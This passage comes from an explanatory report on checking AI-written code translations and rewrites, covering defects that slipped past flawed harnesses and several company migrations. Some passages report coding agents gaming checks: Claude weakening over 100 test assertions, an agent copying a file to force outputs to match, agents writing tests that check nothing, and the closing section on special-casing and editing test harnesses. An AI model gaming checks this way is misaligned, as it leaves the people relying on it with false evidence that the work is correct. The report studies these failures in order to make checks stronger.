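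| AdaTrans | 100 programs | 9 | 1 | at least 75% |
| RustMap | 94 programs | 14 | 1 | – |
| SACTOR | 34 programs | 5 | 5 | at most 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 libraries | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 utilities | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| RustAssure | 2 functions, 2 libraries | 1 | no verdict on record | – |
| Syzygy | 1 program | 1 | no verdict on record | – |
| PtrTrans | 1 project | 1 | no verdict on record | 91% |

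The second column totals nearly 1,000 translations, of which about one in eight has a defect. The total includes many translations that the checks rejected or never judged, so this isn't the error rate among accepted translations. That rate varies widely between systems. His2Trans accepted all eight of its libraries, and two are defective. Hassnain found no defects in the 266 re-tested files that FLOURINE's fuzzer had accepted.

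For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the released check never compared the C and the Rust on an input that exposes the defect. VERT accounts for 48 of the 81.

### VERT: an assertion no run reached

VERT mechanically translates the C code into Rust and compares the language model's Rust with that translation using two tools, the fuzzer bolero and the bounded model checker Kani. In VERT's records, all 48 defective functions pass bolero, and 21 also pass Kani.

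One of the 21 computes hexagonal numbers. The C returns *n*(2*n* − 1). The Rust adds up the first *n* odd numbers, which gives *n*². For *n* = 3 the C returns 15 and the Rust 9. The difference between the two formulas is

*n*(2*n* − 1) − *n*² = *n*(*n* − 1),

which is zero only when *n* is 0 or 1.

The Kani harness runs the language model's Rust with its argument fixed at 12, then lets Kani choose either 0 or 1 as the argument for the mechanical version. It should then assert that the two results are equal, but no run reaches the assertion. Hassnain found the same for all 90 of VERT's recorded Kani passes.

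Making the assertion reachable would not have been enough to catch this fault, because the assertion would still have held if the harness had given both functions 0 or both 1, the only two numbers on which they agree. Giving both functions 12 would have exposed the fault, since the C function returns 276 and the Rust function returns 144. A tester who planted a bug in the Rust would have noticed that Kani still reported a pass.

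The bolero command that VERT released only replays saved inputs, and only 2 of VERT's 506 benchmark programs come with any. VERT's developers didn't note which mode they used when they recorded the passes, so they may have run bolero differently. Hassnain also ran bolero as a real fuzzer, for 30 seconds on each of 36 defective functions that take plain numbers. Bolero reported a failure for 24, but only six of these were real divergences on inputs where the C has no undefined behaviour. So even a working fuzzer would have needed a filter for undefined behaviour to give useful results.

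### Inputs the tests left out

ACTOR (not to be confused with ACToR) accepts a translation if it passes a set of hidden tests. Of the 26 defective translations it accepted, 14 differ from the C only in how they read numbers, for instance by rejecting " 12" because of the space. Nine crash on missing items or on text that is not valid UTF-8, the usual encoding. Hassnain ran his harness on 1,129 of ACTOR's recorded test inputs and found defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected. ACTOR's comparison therefore worked on the inputs it had, but those inputs lacked the irregularities that expose the other defects. How much this matters depends on the input a program receives in use, since one that reads numbers typed by people will eventually receive a stray space.

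More worryingly, His2Trans ran 14 tests of its own for a small C text-buffer library instead of the project's existing tests, and none of the 14 calls `buffer_append_n`, the function whose Rust version ignores the requested length. The project's own test for that function fails on the released Rust, so running it would have caught the defect. A system that replaces a project's tests should at least check that the new tests call every function the old ones did.

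### SACTOR: a printed failure and exit code 0

A check can also run the right input but ignore the part of the result that shows the fault. SACTOR accepts a translation if the C project's end-to-end tests pass when run against the Rust. In its translation of Holdem-Odds, a placeholder function returns "true" for every card. SACTOR's test detects this and prints a failure message, but exits with code 0, which by convention means success. The check reads only the exit code, so it records a pass. In the notation used earlier, obs contained only the exit code, which was the same whether the test succeeded or failed.

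The other four defective translations from SACTOR behave differently from the original C only on inputs that SACTOR's tests don't run. SACTOR does not release the translations behind its main results, so all five defective translations come from the 34 translations that are complete, build, and keep the original C interface.

C2SaferRust's version of `head`, a utility that prints the beginning of a file, drops the last partly filled block of data in some situations. On one of the system's own acceptance tests, it loses 4,095 bytes of the test file. The test sends the output to `/dev/full`, a special file that rejects all writes, so the harness can compare only the exit status and error message. This may be a sensible way to test how `head` reacts to a full disk, but it doesn't check whether `head` prints the right text.

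RustMap's compressor is the third case of this kind. Every file it produces starts with 5,000 zero bytes that the ordinary decompressor rejects, but RustMap's check passed because a recovery tool had repaired the output first.

### C2SaferRust's `tail` and the files FLOURINE rejected

C2SaferRust starts from a mechanical translation of the C and has a language model rewrite it piece by piece. It keeps a new piece only if the tests that passed before still pass. The mechanical version of `tail` agrees with the C, so the model's rewrite broke the `-c` option. The log records this rewrite as passing, but when Hassnain re-ran the 27 selected tests for the system's seven utilities on the released code, two failed, one of them because of this defect. He doesn't establish why the log and the released code disagree.

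FLOURINE rejected all six of the defective files that Hassnain found, including the faulty byte-packing function, but released them by mistake. Its fuzzer compares the full outputs of the C and the Rust, and its logs record the six rejections. Each file was the first candidate from an experiment, and FLOURINE released it instead of a later candidate that it had accepted. The same mix-up affects 20 of the 286 files that Hassnain tested.

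FLOURINE is the best evidence in the study that differential fuzzing works. Hassnain's harness for its numeric functions caught 88% of planted bugs, but he found no defects in any file the fuzzer had accepted. If those 266 files were a random sample, the 3/*n* rule would imply that less than about 1.1% of accepted files have a defect he could detect. The share would probably be higher for larger programs, because 185 of the 286 files contain only short functions that access the fields of a data structure.

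An owner can prevent mistakes like FLOURINE's by having the harness record a cryptographic hash of the exact code it tested, then checking the hash again before release. This takes almost no effort, and it matters more when an agent produces dozens of candidates that no person reads.

Across the systems that record their test inputs, 105 of the 109 defects in accepted translations occur only on inputs the check never ran. Three of the other four passed because the check compared only part of the result, and the fourth is the one in `tail`. The re-test therefore gives good reason to doubt a success rate when the check's inputs or what it compared are unknown, but no reason to doubt full comparison of outputs.

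### How far to trust the re-test

The re-test is a preprint by a single author, though he has published the code and results. Each defect he counted has an input that exposes it and a cause that he confirmed in the Rust source. He discarded 20 of his 180 candidate defects, mostly because the C had undefined behaviour or the input broke a documented condition. He is therefore more likely to have missed defects than to have reported false ones.

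The planted bugs suggest that he missed many defects in some systems. He found nine defects in three of C2SaferRust's utilities with a harness that caught only 20% of planted bugs. That rate can't be used to estimate the total number of defects, because planted bugs differ from a model's mistakes. He counted no defects in the fourth utility, but this doesn't show that it is correct.

The AI system Claude Opus 5.5 helped to write the code, group the divergences, label the defects and draft the paper. A human reviewer agreed with its diagnosis of all nine defects in his blind sample. This is reassuring, but the sample is so small that the result is consistent with an error rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence. The total of 160 depends on how the divergences were grouped, since merging or splitting causes would change it. The number of defective translations depends much less on the grouping.

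The eleven systems may also be atypical, since teams that release runnable code might be more careful than those that don't. Several of the systems date from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the checks would still have the same flaws. For example, VERT's assertion would be unreachable even if a better model had written the Rust.

### Test suites and refactorings

The re-test covers translation between languages. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) studies rewrites within a single language, Python, and measures how many faulty ones pass an ordinary test suite.

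Dristi and Dwyer took 364 programs from three standard collections: all 164 from HumanEval, and 100 each from MBPP and APPS. Six models (CodeLlama, Codestral, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5, Olmo-3 and GPT-4o) rewrote every program twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler. Dristi and Dwyer instructed the models to return the program unchanged if they could not rewrite it safely. Removing rewrites that timed out or did not compile left 3,538 of the 4,368.

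A fuzzer then ran each rewrite and its original on 2,000 inputs for single functions and 1,000 for whole programs. A rewrite with even one mismatch counted as non-equivalent. By this measure, between 19% (GPT-4o) and 35% (Codestral) of the rewrites changed what the program does. Rewrites meant to simplify a program changed its behavior about as often as rewrites meant to speed it up.

| Collection | Tests per program | Rewrites | Non-equivalent | Of these, passed every test | Wrong among accepted |
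|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (21%) | 5.6% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (22%) | 6.8% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22%) | 9.6% |
| All | – | 3,538 | 933 | 202 (22%) | 7.2% |

The collections' own test suites therefore missed about 21% of the non-equivalent rewrites. The last column estimates the share of accepted rewrites that are wrong, which is the number an owner who relies on the tests needs. If every rewrite in which the fuzzer found no fault also passed the tests, the tests accepted 2,605 apparently good rewrites and 202 bad ones, so 7.2% of accepted rewrites are wrong. If some of the 2,605 failed a test, the share is higher.

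APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, but its tests missed about the same share of faulty rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests follow similar paths through the code. The programs in APPS are also more complex, so they may need more tests.

The fuzzer's verdicts depend on its inputs being valid. GPT-4 inferred which inputs each program accepts, and people checked the result in earlier work by the same group. A mistake in the inferred rules could make a harmless difference look like a fault. The fuzzer will also miss rare faults, because it tries only 2,000 inputs. The models are well behind current ones, so the 19% to 35% figure is mainly of historical interest. The share of faults that the tests missed is more useful, but it could also change, because better models may make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving a larger share of subtle ones.

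### What feedback loops add

When a translation fails, most translators send the error back to the model. Weiss and colleagues measured how much this helps on 50 C files averaging 40 lines: 30 from automotive software at Bosch, ten from open-source libraries and ten from programming competitions. Their system compiles the Rust, then fuzzes it against the C, and reports any compiler error or divergence to the model.

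They ran the whole system 20 times and estimated the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds on a file. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

| Calls to the model per run, at most | Rust compiles | Fuzzer finds no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no feedback) | 88% | 69% |
| 2 | 98% | 78% |
| 3 | 98% | 78% |
| 4 | 100% | 78% |
| 5 | 100% | 79% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first round of feedback. After that, starting over is often more worthwhile than another repair. The newer reasoning models o3-mini and GPT-5 mini succeeded more often on the first attempt but benefited similarly from the first round of feedback.

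Feedback also narrowed the gap between models. In a single run without feedback, GPT-4o mini succeeded about 50% more often than Phi-4, a small open model. Feedback reduced that advantage to 13%. Spending on a good check may therefore help an owner more than spending on a slightly better model.

These results measure success with the same fuzzer that supplies the feedback, with no held-out test. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the fuzzer generates inputs until its time runs out instead of replaying a fixed list. The larger risk comes from the number of attempts, since five runs with up to five calls each can produce 25 candidates for one file. If all 25 were wrong and each had an independent 1% chance of passing the fuzzer, at least one would pass about 22% of the time. The real figure is probably lower for files this short, because the fuzzer can explore most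 of the code. ACToR's results come from tests that neither of its agents saw, and they show that repair loops can produce real improvement. Without a held-out test, however, a rising pass rate can't show how much is real improvement and how much is wrong candidates passing by chance.

Even with feedback, most files above 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) failed, while almost all files of up to 500 tokens succeeded. A rejected translation at least does no harm, since the owner knows the work is unfinished.

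### Judging equivalence by reading

A model could also read the two programs and say whether they are equivalent, which would avoid building a harness at all. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, tested this on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. There are 400 pairs in each of six categories:

- C programs with a piece of code removed, which is either dead code that never affects the result or live code that does;
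- programs for graphics processors (written in CUDA) that a compiler has reorganised in different ways;
- short machine-code programs, one of them rewritten by a tool that searches for faster instructions;
- three groups of Python solutions to competition problems, which differ in their algorithm, their variable names or both.

OpenAI's o3-mini did best of 17 models, with 78.0% correct. It scored 88.2% on pairs that differed only in variable names but 59.0% on the CUDA programs. Among the CUDA pairs, it recognised 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. It generally answered "not equivalent" when the programs looked very different.

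Despite that bias, o3-mini still accepted programs that were not equivalent. Li, Wei and colleagues took a CUDA pair that the model had correctly called equivalent and removed one of the instructions that make parallel threads wait for each other. Without it, a thread can read data before another has finished writing it. The model still called the programs equivalent, and did so again when they removed a different waiting instruction. It found both faults only after a hint that such instructions were missing.

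A later model was no better at judging equivalence when the algorithms differed. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026) ran OpenAI's o4-mini on two of the Python groups from EquiBench. It scored 91% on pairs that differed only in names and 82% on pairs that used different algorithms, where o3-mini had scored 84.2%.

Sun and colleagues also built a set of human-written competition solutions in C++, Java and Python, which is closer to checking a translation. When the two programs were in different languages, o4-mini recognised 81% to 85% of equivalent pairs and 87% to 93% of non-equivalent ones, depending on the languages. Its accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder. Between the easiest and hardest problems, the share of equivalent pairs it accepted fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the share of non-equivalent pairs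 it wrongly accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%.

Suppose that one rewrite in ten is wrong and an owner keeps only those the model calls equivalent. With the rates for the easiest problems, about 0.7% of the accepted rewrites would be wrong. With those for the hardest, it would be

(0.1 × 0.333) / (0.1 × 0.333 + 0.9 × 0.542) ≈ 6.4%.

The model would then have rejected nearly half of the good rewrites and reduced the share of bad ones only from 10% to 6.4%. It is least useful on complicated code, where an owner would most want help.

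Sun and colleagues gave o4-mini 900 pairs three times each, and its answers also changed between runs on 18% of them. They then gave 81 pairs that it repeatedly got wrong to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both also failed on 24 of these, so a vote among several models would remove some errors but not all. A few of the supposed errors may be mistakes in the labels, because the study treats two solutions as equivalent if both pass the competition's tests, and weak tests could miss a real difference that a model correctly identified.

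More recent models do much better on small pieces of code. Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWalk*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 to compare pairs of short Java methods without running them, and the models were right 98.8% and 95.3% of the time. When the researchers chained ten methods together on each side, so that each result fed into the next, accuracy fell to 72.3% and 73.3%.

Both models still spotted nearly all of the non-equivalent chains, but their accuracy on equivalent chains dropped from above 97% to about 50%. If ten independent judgements were each right 97% of the time, all ten would be right 74% of the time, so the length of the program made the task harder than the individual comparisons would suggest. Rejecting a correct rewrite is a safer mistake than accepting a wrong one. But ten short methods are tiny compared with Bun's half a million lines, and a judge that rejects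 half of all correct ten-method chains would be little use for a whole program.

A model can also judge equivalence correctly without identifying what changed. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applied up to five small mechanical edits to short Python programs, at most one of which changed what the program does. The best model, Qwen3-235B, judged equivalence correctly for 99.69% of pairs. Mistral-Small-24B was correct for 94.71%, but when told that a pair was not equivalent and asked which kind of edit was responsible, it was right only 54.44% of the time. Stronger models did far better on that question, and GPT-OSS-120B answered it correctly 97.07% of the time. These edits leave most of the program untouched, so they are much easier to follow than a rewrite in another language.

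None of these experiments let the models run the programs, and in practice there is little reason for this restriction. A model can propose an input on which it predicts the programs will differ, and a harness can run both programs on it within seconds. If the outputs differ, the fault is confirmed, however unreliable the model is. If the outputs match, or the model proposes no input, its judgment that the programs are equivalent should not count as a pass.

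## Reports from rewrites that went into use

In 2026 several companies published accounts of machine-written rewrites that replaced working software. Unlike errors in a controlled study, errors in these rewrites reach customers. The accounts are less rigorous than the studies, but they cover larger programs, and some of the inputs came from real users.

### Anthropic's Messages API

*Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the rewrite of the API through which customers and Anthropic's own applications send requests to Claude. Traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, and Anthropic moved the API from Python to Rust to use less processor time on each request. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. Anthropic used the running Python service as the reference because users of a live system often depend on quirks that no test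 covers, and it is hard to write a definition of correct behaviour that includes them all.

In April the first Rust version passed about 98% of the tests but matched the Python version on only about a quarter of the live inputs that Anthropic compared. These figures appear in two news articles that retell the company's account: menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* and *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026) from the Russian site ixbt.com. Both also report that engineers found more than 100 assertions that Claude had weakened when porting the tests.

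The weakened assertions probably explain part of the gap, but there could have been a gap even if they had been left intact, because a test usually checks one feature while a live request passes through many. If a request went through 69 independent steps and each matched 98% of the time, the whole request would match only 0.98^69, or about 25%, of the time. A single common fault, such as a field missing from three responses in four, would also produce a 25% match rate. The low match rate is therefore evidence that the rewrite wasn't ready, but we can't tell from it how many faults the rewrite had.

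A weakened assertion is hard to notice because it still passes on the old program. In its migration guide from July, Anthropic recommends having separate agents check that rewritten tests are as strict as the originals, then running the tests on deliberately broken code to confirm that they fail. The second check is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the test code.

To compare the two versions, Anthropic's engineers sent live requests to both. They ran the model once for each request and replayed its output in the new version, so the comparison covered only the surrounding code. Comparing complete answers from separate model runs would have produced many false alarms, because a language model can answer the same request differently even when the software has no fault.

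Replay can miss errors if the harness compares only the final responses. Suppose a customer's request describes a tool that the model may use, and the Rust code omits that description from the text it prepares for the model. The harness replays an answer that the model gave when the description was included, so the final responses match. In real use, the model would not receive the description. The harness therefore has to compare the prepared text as well, and according to the ixbt.com article, Anthropic compared results at every stage.

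A tool description was missing during the migration. An agent tried to make the results match by copying the description into the project's files, and a developer rejected the change as a temporary workaround. The copy would presumably have matched until somebody edited the original. The change would have passed a comparison of outputs, so catching it depended on a person looking at how the agent had removed the difference.

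The agents worked in an isolated environment and submitted every fix to engineers, who approved or rejected it. The traffic comparison then tested the effect of the fixes. Anthropic also kept the lessons from these reviews for later agents. The company says it did not read the text of customers' requests, which is good for privacy but must make some divergences harder to diagnose.

Anthropic moved public traffic to the Rust version in September without interrupting the service. It reports about 70% less processor use per request, more than 80% less memory use, and a median wait for the first part of an answer that is about 20% shorter. Menow.fr notes that the processor figure comes from one region, and that the waiting time covers a shorter period and only requests from Claude Code, a programming tool. The months that engineers spent on live comparison, after a version that took a week to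 write, are better evidence that the two versions behave the same than these gains, which measure only performance.

### Google's giflib

giflib is a C library for reading and writing GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help rewrite it in Rust in order to reduce the danger from memory errors.

A team that replaces an image decoder in this way may want to remove its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage if a malicious image takes control of the program. Matching outputs alone would be weak evidence that removing the sandbox is safe, no matter how many images the team compared.

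A sandbox exists to stop attackers, who choose their files deliberately and need only one that does harm, even if only one in a trillion would work. A matching picture also doesn't show that a decoder is safe, because the C version can produce the right picture while writing past the end of a buffer.

The best argument for removing the sandbox is therefore that safe Rust prevents memory errors on any input, including files that nobody tested. This guarantee doesn't cover `unsafe` blocks, where the programmer is responsible for memory safety. A Rust library that C programs call usually needs a few of these blocks to handle the pointers it receives. Without the sandbox, memory safety depends on those blocks, the compiler and Rust's standard library being correct.

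A sandbox can also contain problems other than memory errors. A GIF's header stores the image's width and height as 16-bit numbers, so a tiny file can specify an image of 65,535 × 65,535 pixels. At one byte per pixel, that is about 4.3 gigabytes, and a decoder written in safe Rust can still try to allocate it. Safe Rust code can also open files and network connections, which an image decoder has no reason to do. Someone has to check the decoder for both problems before removing the sandbox.

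Removing the sandbox is defensible if someone has read the `unsafe` blocks and something else limits memory use. Many comparisons that find no differences are a good reason to replace the C code with the Rust version, but a much weaker reason to run the Rust version without a sandbox.

### Bun

During the 11-day port of Bun to Rust, Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. The agents translated the Zig source and compared their Rust with it. The finished program was accepted or rejected based on the test suite, which was written in TypeScript and didn't need to be ported. An agent could therefore have weakened the tests only by editing the originals.

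The suite makes 1,386,826 assertions in 60,624 tests on Linux. It makes 1,007,544 on Windows, about 27% fewer, so there is less evidence for Windows. Each assertion compares the new program's behavior with an expected result written earlier. Sumner does not describe systematically running the old and new versions side by side on fresh inputs, although he had a working copy of the old one.

Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that the team didn't skip or delete any tests. He also confirmed by hand that the tests were running, a sensible precaution because a test suite can appear to pass when its tests don't run.

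Some tests failed because the Rust version was better. One test gives Bun a configuration file with 25,000 tables nested inside each other and expects an error. The Rust parser uses less stack memory, so it read the file without an error and failed the test. The expected error came from a limit of the old program rather than a requirement.

After the merge, 19 regressions came to light, all of which the team had fixed by 8 July. Sumner describes four in enough detail to show what the tests had lacked:

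| What went wrong | Old Bun | Rust port at first | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live reloading of web pages | Registers a file that React needs | Skips this step in release builds | Some React projects, in a release build |
| UTF-16 text with a stray byte | Ignores the last byte | Crashes | A byte-order mark followed by an odd number of bytes |
| Storage for long file names | Room for 8.4 million | Room for 270,272 | A very large project |
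| Coloured terminal output | Prints `oxfmt` | Prints `oxfmtr` | Running `bun update -i` and reading the screen |

The live-reloading fault came from replacing Zig's `assert` with Rust's `debug_assert!`. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument in every build, but Rust's release builds omit `debug_assert!` and everything inside its parentheses. The port had placed the call that registers the file there, so the call ran during development but not in the version that users get.

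Sumner says most of the regressions came from code like this, which looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A line-by-line port makes it easier for people to read the old and new code side by side, but it also makes this kind of mistake easy to overlook.

Differential testing against the old Bun would probably have caught some of these faults quickly. A generator that writes a byte-order mark followed by random bytes, varying how many, produces an odd number of bytes after the mark about half the time. Comparing terminal output byte for byte would have exposed the extra "r" on the first package name it affected. The live-reloading fault would have appeared only if the harness tested the release build. Differential testing would probably have missed the file-name limit, because few generators create more than 270,000 long file names.

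A person could not have read the whole port before the merge. The change added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them at 500 lines an hour would take about 2,000 hours, or a working year. Sumner spent about three hours at the start working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and read through the resulting guide. He then read the agents' output as they worked, checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, and read a lot of the Zig and Rust side by side.

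Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong. One change passed memory to an outside library that would free it later, then freed the same memory immediately. The code compiled, but a reviewer caught the error. Such errors remain possible because about 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines are in `unsafe` blocks, many of them where Rust interacts with C or C++.

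Since the merge, the team has run a guided fuzzer on every parser in Bun around the clock. By July it had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes, which people review. The fixes show that the parsers had faults that the million assertions did not catch, though the port may have copied some of them from the old code.

Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since a release on 17 June. Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed, apart from a 10% faster start on Linux. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by searching his installed copy of Claude Code, where he found the names of 563 Rust source files. Millions of installations with so little disruption are valuable evidence for the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, but they provide little evidence about the rest.

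The count of 19 regressions also predates the finished release of Bun 1.4, so it leaves out any that users of that release found later. At the time, the Rust version was available only as a preview or inside other products. The release announcement, which Willison quotes, says that Bun 1.4 fixes over 2,900 issues, but that figure covers the whole release and can't serve as a count of regressions. The announcement also reports 1,517 additional tests from the suite of Node.js, which Bun tries to be compatible with. These tests are more useful because they come from outside the Bun project and can reveal mistakes that Bun's own tests share with its code.

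### Tree-sitter's core

ast-grep is a tool that searches source code by its structure instead of its text. To do this it relies on Tree-sitter, a C library that turns source code into a syntax tree. In *How ast-grep Rewrote Tree-sitter in Rust and Made It 30% Faster*, ast-grep describes how its developer had ChatGPT rewrite the library's core. The first goal was to preserve the behaviour of the C, with the existing tests as the reference. Optimisation came later, which is a good order to follow, because a difference that appears during optimisation must then come from a recent change.

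The project also ran both versions of the core inside ast-grep, which parsed every file in a repository and extracted an outline of its structure. The two outlines were identical. This tests the library on real source code, but an outline only summarizes the syntax tree. If one version parsed `a - b - c` as `(a - b) - c` and the other as `a - (b - c)`, an outline that lists functions and classes would be the same for both. A stricter harness could print and compare the complete trees for every file with little extra effort.

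Speed and memory aren't part of the output, so the project measured them separately:

| Measurement | C core | Rust core | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing speed (C = 100) | 100 | 129.74 | +30% |
| Speed of walking a finished tree (C = 100) | 100 | 110.16 | +10% |
| Processor time for the complete outline | 1.233 s | 0.960 s | −22% |
| Peak memory for the complete outline | 26.52 MiB | 34.43 MiB | +30% |

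The 8 extra megabytes are a minor drawback here. Earlier in the project, though, peak memory exceeded a gigabyte on one large collection of test files, compared with 91.2 MiB at the end. A check that compared only outputs would have accepted the earlier version if its trees were correct.

The new core lacks two features of the original Tree-sitter. When somebody edits a file, the original can reuse the previous tree and parse only what changed, which matters in a text editor. The Rust version can't do this, and it has no built-in support for loading languages compiled to WebAssembly. In the notation used earlier, the developer removed these inputs from *D*. That is a reasonable choice for a tool that always reads complete files, and the account states it openly, but the matching outlines aren't enough to justify using this core in a text editor.

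The developer also rejected an early optimised version that worked and was fast but was unreadable, and the project moved on to a simpler design. Equivalence checks don't cover readability, so someone had to look at the code to make that decision, but the account's main evidence for correctness is still the tests and the outline.

### Keeping bugs on purpose

Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* describes how a single TypeScript service of about 231,000 lines replaced 86 small Go services totaling about 500,000 lines. AI agents wrote all the new code, and the company says the migration took about two weeks. The old services were the reference, and the first rule was to change nothing, so the TypeScript had to reproduce any bugs in the Go.

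Requiring agents to keep every bug makes checking much simpler. Suppose an old service rounds a fee down to a whole cent when it should round to the nearest cent. An agent corrects the rounding, and the harness reports a difference. If agents were free to make improvements, someone would have to work out whether this and every other difference was a correction or a mistake. Under the rule, the harness can reject the change without human review. The company can correct the rounding afterwards, as a separate change that people can discuss.

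The developer Julien Danjou gives another argument for the same policy in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*. Old code contains many fixes that look pointless until someone remembers the customer problem that led to them. An agent can't reliably tell such a fix from a bug, and neither can someone who has never read the code.

The rule of preserving bugs makes no sense for memory errors, which are often the reason for the rewrite, and it keeps security holes in place until someone removes them. A copied bug can also become worse in the new program. Bun's Zig code had an off-by-one error in the storage for long file names, and the port copied it. In the old program the error took effect only after about 8.4 million names. The port mistakenly reduced that limit to about 270,000, so real projects reached it and Bun crashed. Anyone who keeps a bug on purpose should therefore record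 it and the conditions that make it harmless.

Mindstone's old services had no tests, so agents had to write them. The first set executed much of the code, but people who read the tests found that many checked nothing. A typical one supplied a fake user record, ran the service and ended without examining the result. The team deleted the whole set and had the agents write a new one under stricter rules.

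The new test harness records everything a service does, including its response, its calls to other services, the messages it publishes and its changes to the database. A test fails if it leaves any of these effects unchecked. For example, if a service publishes three messages and the test checks only two, the test fails and identifies the third. A test also fails if the response contains an unexpected field or lacks an expected one.

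Each test runs unchanged against the old Go code and the new TypeScript code, with real databases and message queues behind both. The comparison exposed a group of faults in which requests used names like `user_id` but responses used names like `userId`. When the team found a fault like this, it wrote a test that passed on the Go version and failed on the TypeScript version, then searched for the same mistake elsewhere.

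Some values, such as timestamps, differ from run to run, so a test may accept any value for them. Agents did this too often. Mindstone wrote a script that runs the same tests twice and flags each value that the tests leave unchecked but that is the same in both runs. In one service it flagged 57 of 108, all of which the tests could have checked exactly. But a value that stays the same in two runs may still change in a third.

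The method in Mindstone's account is stronger than the conclusions. Mindstone claims that if both versions pass, their behaviour is identical. The harness makes it difficult to ignore part of a result, but the result covers only the tested inputs. About 7,500 tests for 86 services is an average of fewer than 90 each, which can't cover every combination of requests and stored data. Mindstone also counts 86 old services but says that 116 ended up with the two-way test set-up, a difference that needs some explanation. The larger figure may include components that the smaller one leaves out.

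During the migration, the rest of the team kept adding features to the old services, so the reference was changing. Mindstone regularly copied these changes across, each with its own test. Any long migration of a live system will face this problem, because a pass against an earlier version of the reference doesn't cover what developers have added since.

People at Mindstone mostly designed the checks and investigated how agents got around them. AI models reviewed the code, with two reviewers using a different model from the one that wrote it. That is less human review than in Anthropic's migration, where engineers approved each fix.

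Anthropic describes a similar problem in the Python-to-TypeScript port mentioned earlier, which produced 165,000 lines over a weekend. After the port passed all seven of its scenarios, Claude wrote a larger set of tests and ran them on four consecutive nights, fixing what failed. These tests exposed small faults that the scenarios had missed, so passing the scenarios had been weak evidence of equivalence. The engineer discarded two complete translations before keeping the third, which would have been impractical when a translation took a year.

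Danjou's company, Mergify, took a slower route, moving its command-line tool from Python to Rust one command at a time, in more than 40 changes and with a month of review. Danjou can't write Rust and can only roughly follow it. Moving one command at a time keeps each change small and limits the damage from a mistake, but the two languages have to work together until the move is finished. Sumner rejected this approach for Bun because it would have required a lot of temporary code.

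### How far to trust company accounts

These accounts are most credible where they report failures. Anthropic has a strong incentive to present its migrations as successes, so its reports of a one-in-four match rate and 19 regressions deserve more trust than its praise for the method. Mindstone likewise gains nothing by admitting that its first test suite was worthless. These cases show that a rewrite can pass nearly all, or even all, of its tests and still behave differently for users.

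These reports also give a rough idea of costs, but the figures can be incomplete. The Bun port used about $165,000 of model time at list prices before the merge. That excludes the wages of the engineer who supervised it, the security reviews and fuzzing that followed, and the work of fixing regressions. The time a port takes is also easy to understate. Agents finished this one on 14 May, but on 8 July the Rust version of Bun itself was still available only as a preview.

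The savings are much less certain, because no company did the same rewrite both by machine and by hand. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to port Bun by hand. Mindstone's comparison figure of six to seven months comes from two AI models. Nobody knows how many regressions a team of people would have introduced, so 19 could be a good result or a poor one. A Rust version written by hand might also have achieved the same improvements in speed and memory.

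By early July, people had noticed 19 regressions and traced them to the port. That count depends on how many people used the new version and for what, and it can only grow. Dividing the 535,496 lines of Zig by 19 gives one known regression for every 28,000 lines, but that is not the rate at which the port introduced faults.

Selection bias is a more serious problem, because companies seldom publish their failures. If ten companies announce successful rewrites, readers can't tell whether 12 companies tried or 200, so they can't estimate the chance of success from the announcements. The problem gets worse as rewrites become cheaper. Anthropic says that the worst outcome is now to delete the work and start again, and companies rarely write about attempts they delete.

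Such reports would be far more useful if companies also published how many inputs they compared after the last fix, how many of those diverged, how many faults users reported in the first months of use, and how many earlier attempts were abandoned. An outside reader could then apply the 3/*n* rule to the comparison and check the result against the reported faults.

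## When the code-writing agent works against the check

An agent can make a check pass without making the rewrite correct. It can write code that handles only the tested inputs, which is called special-casing. It can weaken a test, for instance by replacing an expected result. It can also change how the check runs, for instance by editing the list of tests or the build settings. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, warns that a harness change that alters which tests run must be distinguished from a legitimate compatibility fix.

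This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a repair loop keeps whatever passes. Suppose an agent repairs the faulty packing function by adding a branch with the right answer for each of the 370 boundary inputs on which it diverged. The function now passes all 375 comparisons in that set. The C code has defined behaviour on 2,147,483,648 inputs, and the repaired function is right on 626 of them, the 256 it already handled and the 370 new ones. A fresh random input would have only a 1 in 3.4 million chance of missing the fault.

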